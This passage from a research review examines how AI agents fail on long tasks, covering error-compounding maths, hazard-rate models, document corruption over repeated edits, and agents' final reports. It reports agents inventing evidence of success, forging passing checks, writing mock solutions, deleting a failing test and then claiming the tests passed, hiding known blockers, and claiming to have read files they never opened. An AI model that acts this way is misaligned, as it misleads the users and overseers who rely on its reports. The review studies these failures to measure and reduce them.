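In 26% of Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the agent claimed success, citing invented evidence. In 15% this was its main behaviour after lock-in. Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour in the 65 task categories that none of their five models could solve. Agents there presented placeholder output as real results or stopped early instead of admitting failure. Most of Zhao and colleagues' runs come from the same collection, so this is not separate confirmation.

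Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabrication is a response to failure, not a cause of it. In their data, 84% of fabrication began at or after lock-in, and the median starting point was lock-in itself. But the definition of lock-in may produce part of this result. An agent that begins inventing results has usually stopped trying to solve the task, so annotators will see no recovery after that step and may place lock-in there. The other 16% began while recovery still seemed possible, and in those runs fabrication may have helped cause the failure.

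Invented material can start a failure in other settings. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 25 of the 95 failures began when an agent claimed a fact or result it didn't have, or a check it hadn't done. Nearly all of these came from CaptainAgent, where fabrication was the origin of 39% of failures, compared with 7% in Magentic-One. These agents usually invented something they needed to continue, whereas Zhao and colleagues' agents invented proof that they had finished.

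Rahman and colleagues found that some runs counted as solved had a fabricated result, and a few others had destroyed data. Agents wrote mock solutions or forged a passing check, most often on open-ended, science-like tasks without an automatic test.

### How reliable the labels are

Hindsight weakens these labels, and so does disagreement between annotators about which step to mark. In *LongRCA Bench*, pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and in 38.1% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart.

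Zhao and colleagues report much better agreement on their three time points, with a weighted kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.94. Their runs were much shorter, which makes the task easier, and a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The two annotators also started from the same draft by Claude, so they may have agreed partly because both accepted its suggestion. Agreement seems to fall as runs get longer. Qi and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.91 on customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, but only 0.67 on coding runs averaging 120.

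A median over a thousand runs can stay accurate even when annotators often disagree, if they err in both directions. It would shift if Claude's drafts consistently placed errors too early or too late, and Zhao and colleagues don't report a test with annotators who never saw a draft. The label on any single run is less reliable than the median.

Wang and colleagues' best outside check on Claude's labels is Who&When, a set of runs labeled by humans. Claude's labels placed the error's origin within one step of the human label in 59% of runs, but in only 45% of the longer, hand-crafted ones. The human labels also have problems. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and in 21 of them the human labelers blamed an agent other than the orchestrator.

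The medians may understate the true gap between the error and the end of the run because of which runs were excluded. Zhao and colleagues set out to collect 5,040 runs and left out 1,197 that ended abnormally or never finished. Li and colleagues also removed runs that timed out. An agent that makes an early mistake and then continues without progress until it times out would be missing from both datasets.

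### Newer agents and errors that outlast the run

Zhao and colleagues began collecting runs in May 2025, with models that are now well behind the best. Their 21 combinations solved between 19% and 45% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each succeeded in 81.8% of single attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a later version of the benchmark. Those models are no longer the newest either.

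No study appears to have repeated these step-by-step measurements on late-2026 models. Rahman and colleagues' science runs include newer models such as GPT-5.5, but they number only 102 across eight models. Newer agents fail less often, so the overall failure rates are out of date. Changes in timing are harder to predict. If better models mostly stop making careless assumptions, the remaining failures may start later, at the difficult part of the task. If they take on much longer tasks, an error at step 7 could be followed by hundreds more steps.

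None of the three studies covers what happens after delivery. Their runs took place in test environments that shut down when the agent finished. If an agent damaged a file that nobody opened until the following month, data like these would not show when the damage first became visible, because the log ends with the run.

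## Error compounding: what the arithmetic predicts and what it leaves out

A well-known argument predicts, without looking at any logs, that agents must fail at long tasks. It assumes that every step succeeds with the same probability p, that the steps are independent, so an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at the next, and that nobody repairs an error, so a single one ruins the task. An agent then completes n steps with probability

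S(n) = pⁿ.

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 10-step task 90% of the time, a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 500-step task less than 1% of the time. To find the longest task it completes with a given success rate s, set pⁿ equal to s and take logarithms. This gives n ln(p) = ln(s), so the horizon is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Step accuracy p | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
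|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |

When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so an agent with a tenth of the error rate can do tasks ten times as long.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive this formula and trace its assumptions to the computer scientist Yann LeCun. In a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". His steps were tokens, the word fragments a language model produces one at a time. Sinha and colleagues use the same equation to argue for optimism, because raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% looks negligible on a test of single steps but makes the horizon ten times longer.

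The value of p also depends on what counts as a step. Sinha and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 look up and add numbers within a single answer, and it handled 2,176 of them with at least 80% accuracy. By the formula, its accuracy per addition was about 99.99%. The same model solved fewer than half of the Terminal-Bench tasks that Zhao and colleagues studied, where a step might mean diagnosing a broken server.

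### Is the failure rate constant?

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. In the pⁿ argument, it is always 1 − p. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tested the idea of a constant hazard rate on data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which its curve crosses 50%.

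Ord found that a constant hazard per minute of human time fitted the curves about as well as METR's own formula did. Success then falls like the activity of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the same number as its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model puts the 80% horizon at ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

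People did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6% at twelve hours, but METR's graph shows them above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

Gus Hamilton then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp[−(t/λ)^k].

The parameter λ sets the time scale, and k sets how the hazard changes over time. The hazard stays constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, mostly near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.37, the calculated human success rate at twelve hours is 22%, which agrees with METR's graph. Hamilton's findings persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

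The two versions differ a good deal away from the 50% mark. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, they give these success rates:

| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% |

The same agent could complete tasks of up to 52 seconds with 99% reliability under a constant hazard, but only 3 seconds under the Weibull curve. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord therefore considers the 99% horizons deeply uncertain, although much useful work needs that level of reliability.

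### Why success curves cannot show the risk within a task

METR's success rate at one hour comes from one set of tasks and its rate at four hours from another, and the sets may differ in more than length. Because the curve doesn't follow any agent through a task, it doesn't establish that the hazard declines during one. If the hazard did decline, an agent that had completed its early steps without failing would be less likely to fail at each later step.

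Suppose the hazard is constant within every task, but half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100 minutes. Over the whole collection, success falls from 100% to 72% in the first 10 minutes, a loss of 28%. Between 50 and 60 minutes it falls from 37% to 34%, a loss of about 9% of the remaining successes. By then nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, so the hazard appears to decline.

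Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Ruiqi Zhao works out its extent in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). Under a standard model of varying difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 shows only that k within a task is at least 0.6. Large enough differences between tasks can make even a rising hazard look like a falling one, so the true value could be 1 or 2, and measuring the curve more precisely would not settle which.

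Tasks do differ this much in practice. Shen and colleagues ran one agent eight times on each of 150 coding tasks, and it succeeded in 68% of runs. If the agent had had a 68% chance of success on every task, it would have solved about 7 tasks in all eight runs and almost certainly would not have failed any task in all eight. It actually solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and failed 28 tasks in all eight.

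The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

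The decay rate also depends on the kind of work. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models on tasks that would take a human from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours, giving partial credit for finished parts. From the shortest tasks to the longest, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

### What repeated runs add

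Running the same task twice helps separate differences between tasks from chance within a task. The two runs will always have the same result if some tasks are always solvable and the others never are, but they will often have different results if the outcome is mostly luck.

Ruiqi Zhao turns this into a measurement. Suppose a task of length t and difficulty Z has a success probability of exp[−Z(t/λ)^k]. Two independent runs both succeed with the square of that probability:

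exp[−2Z(t/λ)^k] = exp[−Z(2^(1/k) · t/λ)^k].

The right-hand side is the chance of succeeding once at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard (k = 1), solving a task twice is therefore as likely as solving a task of double the length once. The factor is 3.2 when k = 0.6 and 1.4 when k = 2. It doesn't depend on the difficulty Z, so the comparison doesn't require knowing how hard each task is.

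Ruiqi Zhao found no clear evidence of a declining hazard for any model in METR's public data. In the older of two data releases, the results for the five strongest models pointed to a rising hazard. The newer release gave weaker support for a rising hazard. Three of the five strong models that could be compared across separate batches of runs showed one, but none of ten models did in another check limited to tasks that people had been timed on.

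Even a firm result would describe the course of a run only if a four-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. Longer tasks may instead be harder throughout. If their difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time they take a human, k comes out above 1 even if no run becomes riskier as it proceeds. To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to stop the same task at several lengths and repeat each version many times.

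So METR's curves don't show whether an agent becomes safer or less safe as it gets further into a task. A general rule may not exist. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability over such tasks.

### Does one error make the next more likely?

The independence premise is easier to test, because an experimenter can insert errors and see what happens. Sinha and colleagues did this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with an integer between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result.

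Nearly all the models tested did the first addition almost perfectly. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce this result, but the model scored well above that on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen in later turns.

Sinha and colleagues did not count an inherited wrong total as a new error. If the total should be 40 but the model has 50, and the next number is 7, then 57 counts as a correct step. The decline therefore came from new mistakes. The model may have made them because the text it had to read was getting longer, or because it was reacting to the mistakes already in that text.

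To tell these apart, they rewrote the model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the earlier answers contained no errors, smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length itself reduced their accuracy. The largest models tested, with more than 200 billion parameters, stayed nearly perfect. But as the share of inserted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell for large models too, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. It probably occurs because language models learn to continue a text in keeping with what came before, which makes another wrong sum more likely after many wrong sums.

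The effect largely disappeared in models that reason at length before answering. For Qwen3's thinking versions, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the setup removed earlier reasoning from the context. Removing old turns also helped non-thinking models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

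Nearly all current agents use thinking models, so this violation of independence probably matters less than it did. But immunity to self-conditioning doesn't correct earlier errors. A thinking model that starts from a total of 50 instead of 40 can add the next hundred numbers perfectly and still be wrong by 10 at the end. Similarly, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder wrote page after page without an error message.

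### Short bursts and lasting damage

Wrong steps cluster in real agent runs. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks, 3.0% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of the steps after a wrong one. In terminal tasks the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These two percentages are enough to work out how common wrong steps are in the long run, if the chance of a wrong step depends only on the step before. Let w be the share of wrong steps. Over a long period, agents must enter the wrong state as often as they leave it:

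(1 − w) × 0.030 = w × (1 − 0.404).

This gives w = 0.030/0.626, or about 4.8%. The average run of consecutive wrong steps lasts 1/(1 − 0.404), or about 1.7 steps. For terminal tasks, the same calculations give 11% and 2.4 steps.

The simple formula underestimates the share of error-free runs because errors cluster. Software runs averaged 28 steps. If 4.8% of steps were wrong at random, only 25% of runs of that length would be free of errors. When the same number of wrong steps come in bursts, they affect fewer runs. An agent that starts from a sound state has a 97% chance of getting each step right until its first error, so it has a 43% chance (0.97²⁸) of completing 28 steps without one.

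Terminal agents typically left a burst of errors after two or three steps, but they seldom went on to solve the task. These labels count a sensible action as correct even when it is based on a damaged file, so a burst can end while the state is still wrong.

Of the failed software and terminal runs, 84.1% ended on a step that looked correct. The same calculation implies that 95% of all software steps and 89% of all terminal steps look correct. The last step of a failed run is therefore slightly more likely to look wrong than an ordinary step, and the 84.1% figure mostly reflects how rare visibly wrong steps are.

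The jump from 3.0% to 40.4% also does not prove that errors cause further errors, because mixing easy and hard runs inflates it. In an invented collection, 95% of runs have a 1.8% chance of error at each step and the other 5% have a 62% chance, perhaps because the agent lacks a tool it needs. No step influences the next, but a run with a wrong step is probably one of the 5%. In this collection, a step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 41% of the time after a wrong one, almost exactly the pattern in the software data.

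The real runs surely contain some of both. When language models classified the mistakes, the share that were new rather than consequences of earlier ones fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. This supports the idea that errors lead to further errors within a run, but the two models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were new. The experiment in which Sinha and colleagues inserted errors is better evidence that earlier errors cause later ones, though only for adding numbers.

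### What repair does to the formula

The premise that nobody repairs an error is the least realistic of the three. Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 runs, of which 610 succeeded. Only 29% of those successes, about 177 runs, were free of errors. If every error had made its run fail, the agents would have succeeded about 10% of the time instead of 34%.

Suppose an agent makes an error at each step with probability ε and later repairs a fraction r of its errors. Only the unrepaired ones ruin the task, so

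S(n) = [1 − ε(1 − r)]ⁿ.

With a 1% error rate and no repair, the 50% horizon is 69 steps. If the agent repairs nine errors out of ten, the horizon is 693 steps, the same as for an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none.

If all damage remains repairable, the chance of success need not shrink towards zero as a task gets longer. If sound work breaks with probability ε at each step and broken work is repaired with probability g, the chance that the work is sound settles at g/(g + ε). With ε = 0.01 and g = 0.10, that is about 91%, however long the task lasts, while the original formula gives less than 1% after 500 steps.

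Real tasks probably fall between these cases, because agents repair some errors easily and seldom notice those that produce no error message. For example, an agent might make an error on 1% of its steps, fix the nine tenths that produce a message, and never notice the rest. Its 50% horizon would again be 693 steps, determined by the hidden errors alone. Halving the hidden errors would double the horizon, whereas halving the visible ones would only save time.

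Time horizons have grown far beyond what LeCun's argument seemed to allow. METR published its latest measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about forty times Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in early 2025, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because METR has since added longer tasks.

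If a week's work took an agent 2,000 steps (an invented figure), a 50% success rate would mean about one unrepaired error every 2,900 steps. Agents almost certainly mistype commands and misread files more often than that, so they must be repairing most of their errors. The horizon depends only on the rate of unrepaired errors, ε(1 − r), so it can't show how much of its growth comes from fewer errors and how much from more repairs.

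Faisal's report also notes that models still fall short of people on open-ended work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer. This would make sense if models need checks that reveal their errors before they can repair them. But judgement may simply be harder for models, whether or not they can repair their errors.

### Are the first steps riskier?

In Zhao and colleagues' failed runs, the median decisive error came at step 7, against a median length of 27 steps. This does not show that agents are especially error-prone at the beginning, because even a constant hazard produces more failures early than late. Every run goes through the first steps, but only the runs that have not yet failed can fail at later ones.

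A rough illustration shows the size of this effect. Treat every run as 27 steps long, with the same chance of a decisive error at each step. To match the observed success rate of 34%, the chance of getting past a single step must be 0.34^(1/27), or about 96.1%, which leaves a hazard of 3.9% per step. Since 66% of runs fail, the median failure comes when 33% have failed and 67% have not:

n = ln(0.67) / ln(0.961) ≈ 10.

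A constant hazard puts the median decisive error near step 10, compared with step 7 in the data. A median of 7 would require a hazard of about 5.6% for the first seven steps and 3.3% afterwards. On these numbers, the early steps are riskier, but by less than a factor of two.

The result depends heavily on the assumed length. Some very long runs raised the mean length of failed runs to 42 steps. Using 42 instead of 27 moves the expected median to about step 16, which makes the beginning look much riskier. Neither figure is quite right, because failed runs often continue for many steps after the decisive error, and that extra length is partly a result of the failure.

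Differences between tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose 73% of runs face an 8% chance of a decisive error at every step and the other 27% face none. Over 27 steps, about 35% of runs succeed and the median error comes near step 7. These results match the observed figures, even though no run is riskier at the start than later.

The restart experiments of Shen and colleagues reduce this problem by excluding tasks that the agent solved or failed every time or nearly every time. In 47 failed coding runs, the largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through. Given that the agents solved these tasks about 44% of the time, a constant hazard would put the median near 40%. The earlier observed median suggests some extra risk early on, at least in coding. In 35 of the 47 runs, the largest drop came no later than the agent's first edit, usually while it was reading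 files and settling on a wrong diagnosis.

However, 30 of the 47 runs lost their chance of success gradually, with no single step responsible for half of the loss. In these runs, the position of the largest drop is a rough guide, and even the full set of restarts was often not enough to identify the exact step.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) examined 2,790 annotated runs of research agents, which search for information and write up an answer. In failed runs, the first error was most common near the beginning and the end. If the chance of error were the same at every step, first errors would normally become less common toward the end, because fewer runs would still be free of errors. Some of these agents may do sound research and make their first mistake when they write the answer.

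## Damage that accumulates in files over repeated edits

When an agent edits the same document many times, each edit starts from the previous version. If the second edit gets a figure wrong, the third starts from the wrong figure, and the agent usually has nothing to check it against. Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how much damage builds up this way in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026). They tested 19 language models on their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which covers 52 types of professional document, from recipes and subtitles to crystal structures and Python code.

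### A ledger split up and merged back

Testing whether a document is still correct after twenty edits would normally require somebody to write out the correct version. Laban and colleagues avoid this by pairing every edit with its inverse. For example, they ask a model to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by expense category. They then give those files to a new session of the same model and ask it to merge them into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result should match the original ledger.

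These two edits make one round trip, which the paper counts as two interactions. The next round trip, such as converting the amounts to euros and back, starts from the merged ledger, including any damage it has picked up. A full run takes one document through ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

The sessions share no conversation history, so an error can pass from one edit to the next only through the files. In the main experiment the models also had no tools, so they were not working as agents. They received every file as text and wrote out the new files in full. The text included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the edit didn't need, such as Hack Club's reimbursement policy.

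A separate program for each type of document scores the result by comparing the contents of the original and the returned version. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each make up 40% of the score, and the tips make up 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't change the score, but writing 800 g lowers it a lot. Laban and colleagues tested each program by deleting parts of documents. With a tenth of the document missing, for example, the score had to be 90% or lower.

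### What was left after 20 interactions

The three best models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 models was about 50. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a type of document if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python was the only type for which most models were ready (17 of the 19). Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 types.

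Much of the content behind the 25-point loss was still in the files but wrong, although the paper describes it as lost. For the two Claude models tested, missing items explained only 22% to 27% of the loss. In a ledger of 100 equally weighted entries, a loss the size of Claude Opus 4.6's would mean six or seven missing entries and about twenty incorrect ones. Somebody might notice that the ledger had got shorter, but a wrong amount in a correctly formatted entry is much harder to spot.

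Average scores fell smoothly, but the scores of individual documents did not. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 14% of runs, and at least one by the end in 55% of runs. These drops account for 81% of the points it lost. Many round trips did almost no damage, so someone who checked the document after two or three good ones could easily have concluded that the model was safe to leave unsupervised.

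Severe damage to a document seldom prevented further edits. A model can still sort a ledger by date, for example, when the amounts in it are wrong. Laban and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge whether models had really attempted the edits in a sample of round trips. Where the score had fallen below 20%, the models still carried out the instruction fully or partly in 82% of cases. Earlier damage had made the edit impossible in only 8%, for instance by removing the items it was supposed to change.

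### Why the scores fall more slowly than compounding predicts

GPT-5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip. If every round trip preserved the same share of what was still correct, as in the simple compounding formula, ten of them would leave

0.943¹⁰ ≈ 0.56,

or 56%. The model actually kept 71.5%. All 19 models ended above the level that compounding predicts, though some only slightly:

| Model | After one round trip | After ten, by compounding | After ten, measured |
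|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 39% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 41% | 48.3% |

GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored almost the same after one round trip but differed by nearly 16 points after ten, a gap that a short test would not have shown.

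Similarity scores from successive round trips don't always multiply. Each score compares the document with the original, so damaging an entry that is already wrong doesn't lower the score further. Suppose every round trip garbles six entries in a ledger of 100. The score stays at 94% if they are the same six each time, perhaps because they have an unusual format, but falls to 40% after ten round trips if they are six new ones each time. Compounding gives 54%, which is right only if each round trip damages 6% of the entries that are still sound.

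Scores can also go back up. In an average run, GPT-5.4's drops added up to 32.7 points, but its net loss was 28.5, so it regained about 4 points. A later edit might, for example, fix a formatting mistake that had kept the scoring program from reading part of the file.

Repetition probably has a larger effect. The documents came with about seven edits each on average, so most runs started repeating edits before the tenth round trip. To test the effect of repetition, Laban and colleagues took one document from each of 50 types and applied the same edit and its inverse ten times. GPT-5.4's score fell only from 94.0% to 87.1%, compared with a final score of 66.9% when the edits varied. An edit seems to do most of its damage the first time. For example, if splitting the ledger loses the notes attached to some entries, splitting it again can't lose those notes a second time. Laban and colleagues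 expect that ten different edits would have done more damage than they found in their main experiment.

But the slowdown began before many edits had repeated. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4% after five round trips, while compounding would give 75%. Some of this gap could come from averaging over very different documents, just as success rates fall more slowly over a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose two thirds of the documents never lose anything, and the other third lose 17% of their remaining content at every round trip. The average score is then 94.3% after one round trip and 72% after ten, almost exactly GPT-5.4's results, even though each document's score compounds exactly.

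With a mixture that simple, the average would never fall below 67%, but GPT-5.4's score fell to 58.7% when Laban and colleagues extended the test to 50 round trips. The losses became smaller but did not stop, although by then the model was repeating the same few edits.

### Longer documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document length with GPT-5.4 on five documents, each cut to six lengths. At 1,000 tokens, the score fell from 97.3% after one round trip to 91.4% after ten. At 10,000 tokens, it fell from 90.1% to 59.9%. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten.

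Longer documents suffer more damage, but the figures don't show the snowball effect the paper describes, in which document size and the number of edits multiply each other's harm. If every round trip did the same extra damage to a longer document, the extra loss would be ten times as large after ten round trips as after one, but it was only about five times as large. The results are also noisy, with five documents at each size. After one round trip, the 6,000-token versions scored better than the 4,000-token ones.

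Irrelevant files lowered scores slightly at first and more later. Without them, GPT-5.4 scored 0.4 points higher after one round trip and 6.3 points higher after ten. This more than tenfold increase fits the idea of a snowball better than the results for size do. The benefit of removing the files also grew more than tenfold for GPT-5.2, from 0.7 points to 8.4, but only about doubled for GPT-5.1, from 3.3 to 6.5.

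### Would a better harness have prevented it?

A model that writes out a whole document to change part of it can damage any line in it. Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a simple harness for reading, writing and deleting files and running Python code. All four did worse than without tools, by about 6 points on average after 20 interactions. GPT-5.4 ended at 68.3% with tools and 71.5% without them. Tools should have reduced the risk of damage, because an agent can use them to change one line and leave the rest of the file alone. The models with tools also had the advantage of not having to open the irrelevant files.

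In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News thread about the paper, the user simonw objected that reading a file and then writing it back is the same round trip through the model with an extra step. Coding agent harnesses usually have one command that replaces an exact piece of text and another that inserts a line. With these commands, the rest of the file never passes through the model's output, so the model can't miscopy it.

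This is a strong objection to applying the tool results to current coding agents, though it is less clear how much such commands would help on these tasks. Splitting a ledger by category requires judging every entry, and replacing single pieces of text doesn't make those judgements more accurate. An agent could, however, decide only each entry's category and let a Python program move the lines, which would protect the amounts and dates from copying errors. The harness allowed this, but GPT-5.4 relied on code alone in only 45% of its edits and wrote the files out itself in 49%. Instructions to favour code might have changed the result.

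Microsoft, the researchers' employer, replied to the debate in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. It calls the benchmark a stress test and says that the harness does not represent production systems, which can reduce the damage with verification, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the reply gives no measurements of such systems. Laban similarly said in IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* that the figures don't measure business results or user satisfaction.

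### Would a person have noticed?

Nobody checked the files between edits in the experiment, though many real users would. The losses were infrequent but severe, which should make them easier to notice, because one edit that ruins a third of a ledger is easier to see than a hundred small errors. But a quick look mostly catches missing content, and the stronger models mostly altered content rather than removing it. To find a changed amount, the user would need to compare the ledger with a saved original or the receipts.

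A user who intervenes can also cause damage. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) examines agents that are falsely told their work is wrong. In one example, a configuration file held the approved exchange rate of 0.92 euros to the dollar, and the user pasted in a line saying that the rate had moved to 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a second agent change the file, confirmed that the new number was there, and told the user that the file now matched the live rate. It did not check whether the rate had actually moved. The same model admitted to a supposed mistake and then damaged correct work in about 35% of runs.

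### Are round trips a fair test?

Splitting a ledger and merging it again are each ordinary requests, though hardly anyone would do both ten times. The merge is included mainly to provide a known correct answer. But a low score can't show whether the model damaged the ledger while splitting it or while merging it, and a user who only wanted the separate files wouldn't be affected by a bad merge.

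The design of DELEGATE-52 makes the models look better than they are in one respect, because they carried out only part of the instruction in about one edit in six, and a partly completed edit is easier to reverse. It also makes everyday editing look riskier than it is, because Laban and colleagues deliberately chose edits that transform much of the document and left out those that only add to it. Asking an agent to correct one entry in a ledger should lead to much smaller losses than those in DELEGATE-52, provided the agent edits only that entry.

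*WordInferBench* (2026) compares the edited Word file with a correct version instead of using a round trip. It scores separately whether the agent made the right change and whether it left everything else intact. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but someone has to prepare the correct version of every task in advance.

### Newer models

The models that Laban and colleagues tested are now several generations old, and there seems to be no published rerun of DELEGATE-52 on the models of late 2026. Final scores rose steeply across the earlier models, from 14.7% for GPT-4o (November 2024 version) to 71.5% for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). Current models probably do considerably better than that, especially in a good harness, so the 25% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for them.

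More recent tests suggest that the problem persists. In July, *DocOps* (2026) found that agents often lost track of the document as a whole while making edits that looked right, or broke formulas, validation rules and heading levels while making a local change. In November, *WordEval* (2026) tested eight agent systems on purpose-made Word documents. Even the strongest scored lower when making several edits to one document than when making only one. Some drop is unsurprising, since several edits give an agent more chances to go wrong. Neither test follows a document through a long series of separate sessions, as DELEGATE-52 does.

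## Errors found after delivery, and whether repairs then reach the cause

An agent usually delivers finished work with a short written report. Few people also read the full log, so how soon they find an error depends largely on what the agent includes in the report.

### What agents leave out of the final report

Suppose an agent has to total a company's sales for the year and cannot find the file for March. It uses February's figures instead and delivers a table with all twelve months. The missing file produced an error message during the run, so the problem was visible early. But if the agent's report doesn't mention the message, the person who receives the table sees nothing wrong until somebody compares it with the accounts.

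OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did worse than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two tests of whether an agent mentions what blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, relays the card's summary that the models were more likely to omit "known obstacles".

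These omissions involved problems the agents knew about. An agent that has met an obstacle can report it if prompted, which is probably why the Codex instructions helped. No instruction about reporting would have helped the website agent, because it had not noticed that it was in the wrong folder.

For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI had models regenerate the last turn of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff. A monitoring program flagged minor misbehaviour on 13.6% of the tasks for GPT-6 Astra, down from 19.5% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Minor misbehaviour includes more than overstating the agent's success, so these figures are not rates of misleading reports.

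The OverclaimBench benchmark measures misleading reports directly. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve agents to review collections of code or documents and compared each final report with the transcript. In two thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened. In about four out of five of those runs, it did not tell the user, and often it claimed to have read everything. So in about 53% of all runs (four fifths of two thirds), the agent did not disclose that its review was incomplete.

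Runs in which the agent falsely claimed to have read every file missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs in which it opened them all. Skipping the files is enough to explain the difference, since an agent that admitted to skipping them would have missed the same defects. The false claim causes harm later, when the user sees no reason to check the skipped files. Letting the agent split the reading among subagents increased the number of files covered but did not make the reports accurate.

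Serious cases are much rarer in everyday work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that published the study. In one session, an agent noted in its reasoning that it had removed a failing test, then reported the tests as converted. These results don't conflict with OverclaimBench's, because Zhang counts a case as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences, while OverclaimBench counts any undisclosed gap.

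### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

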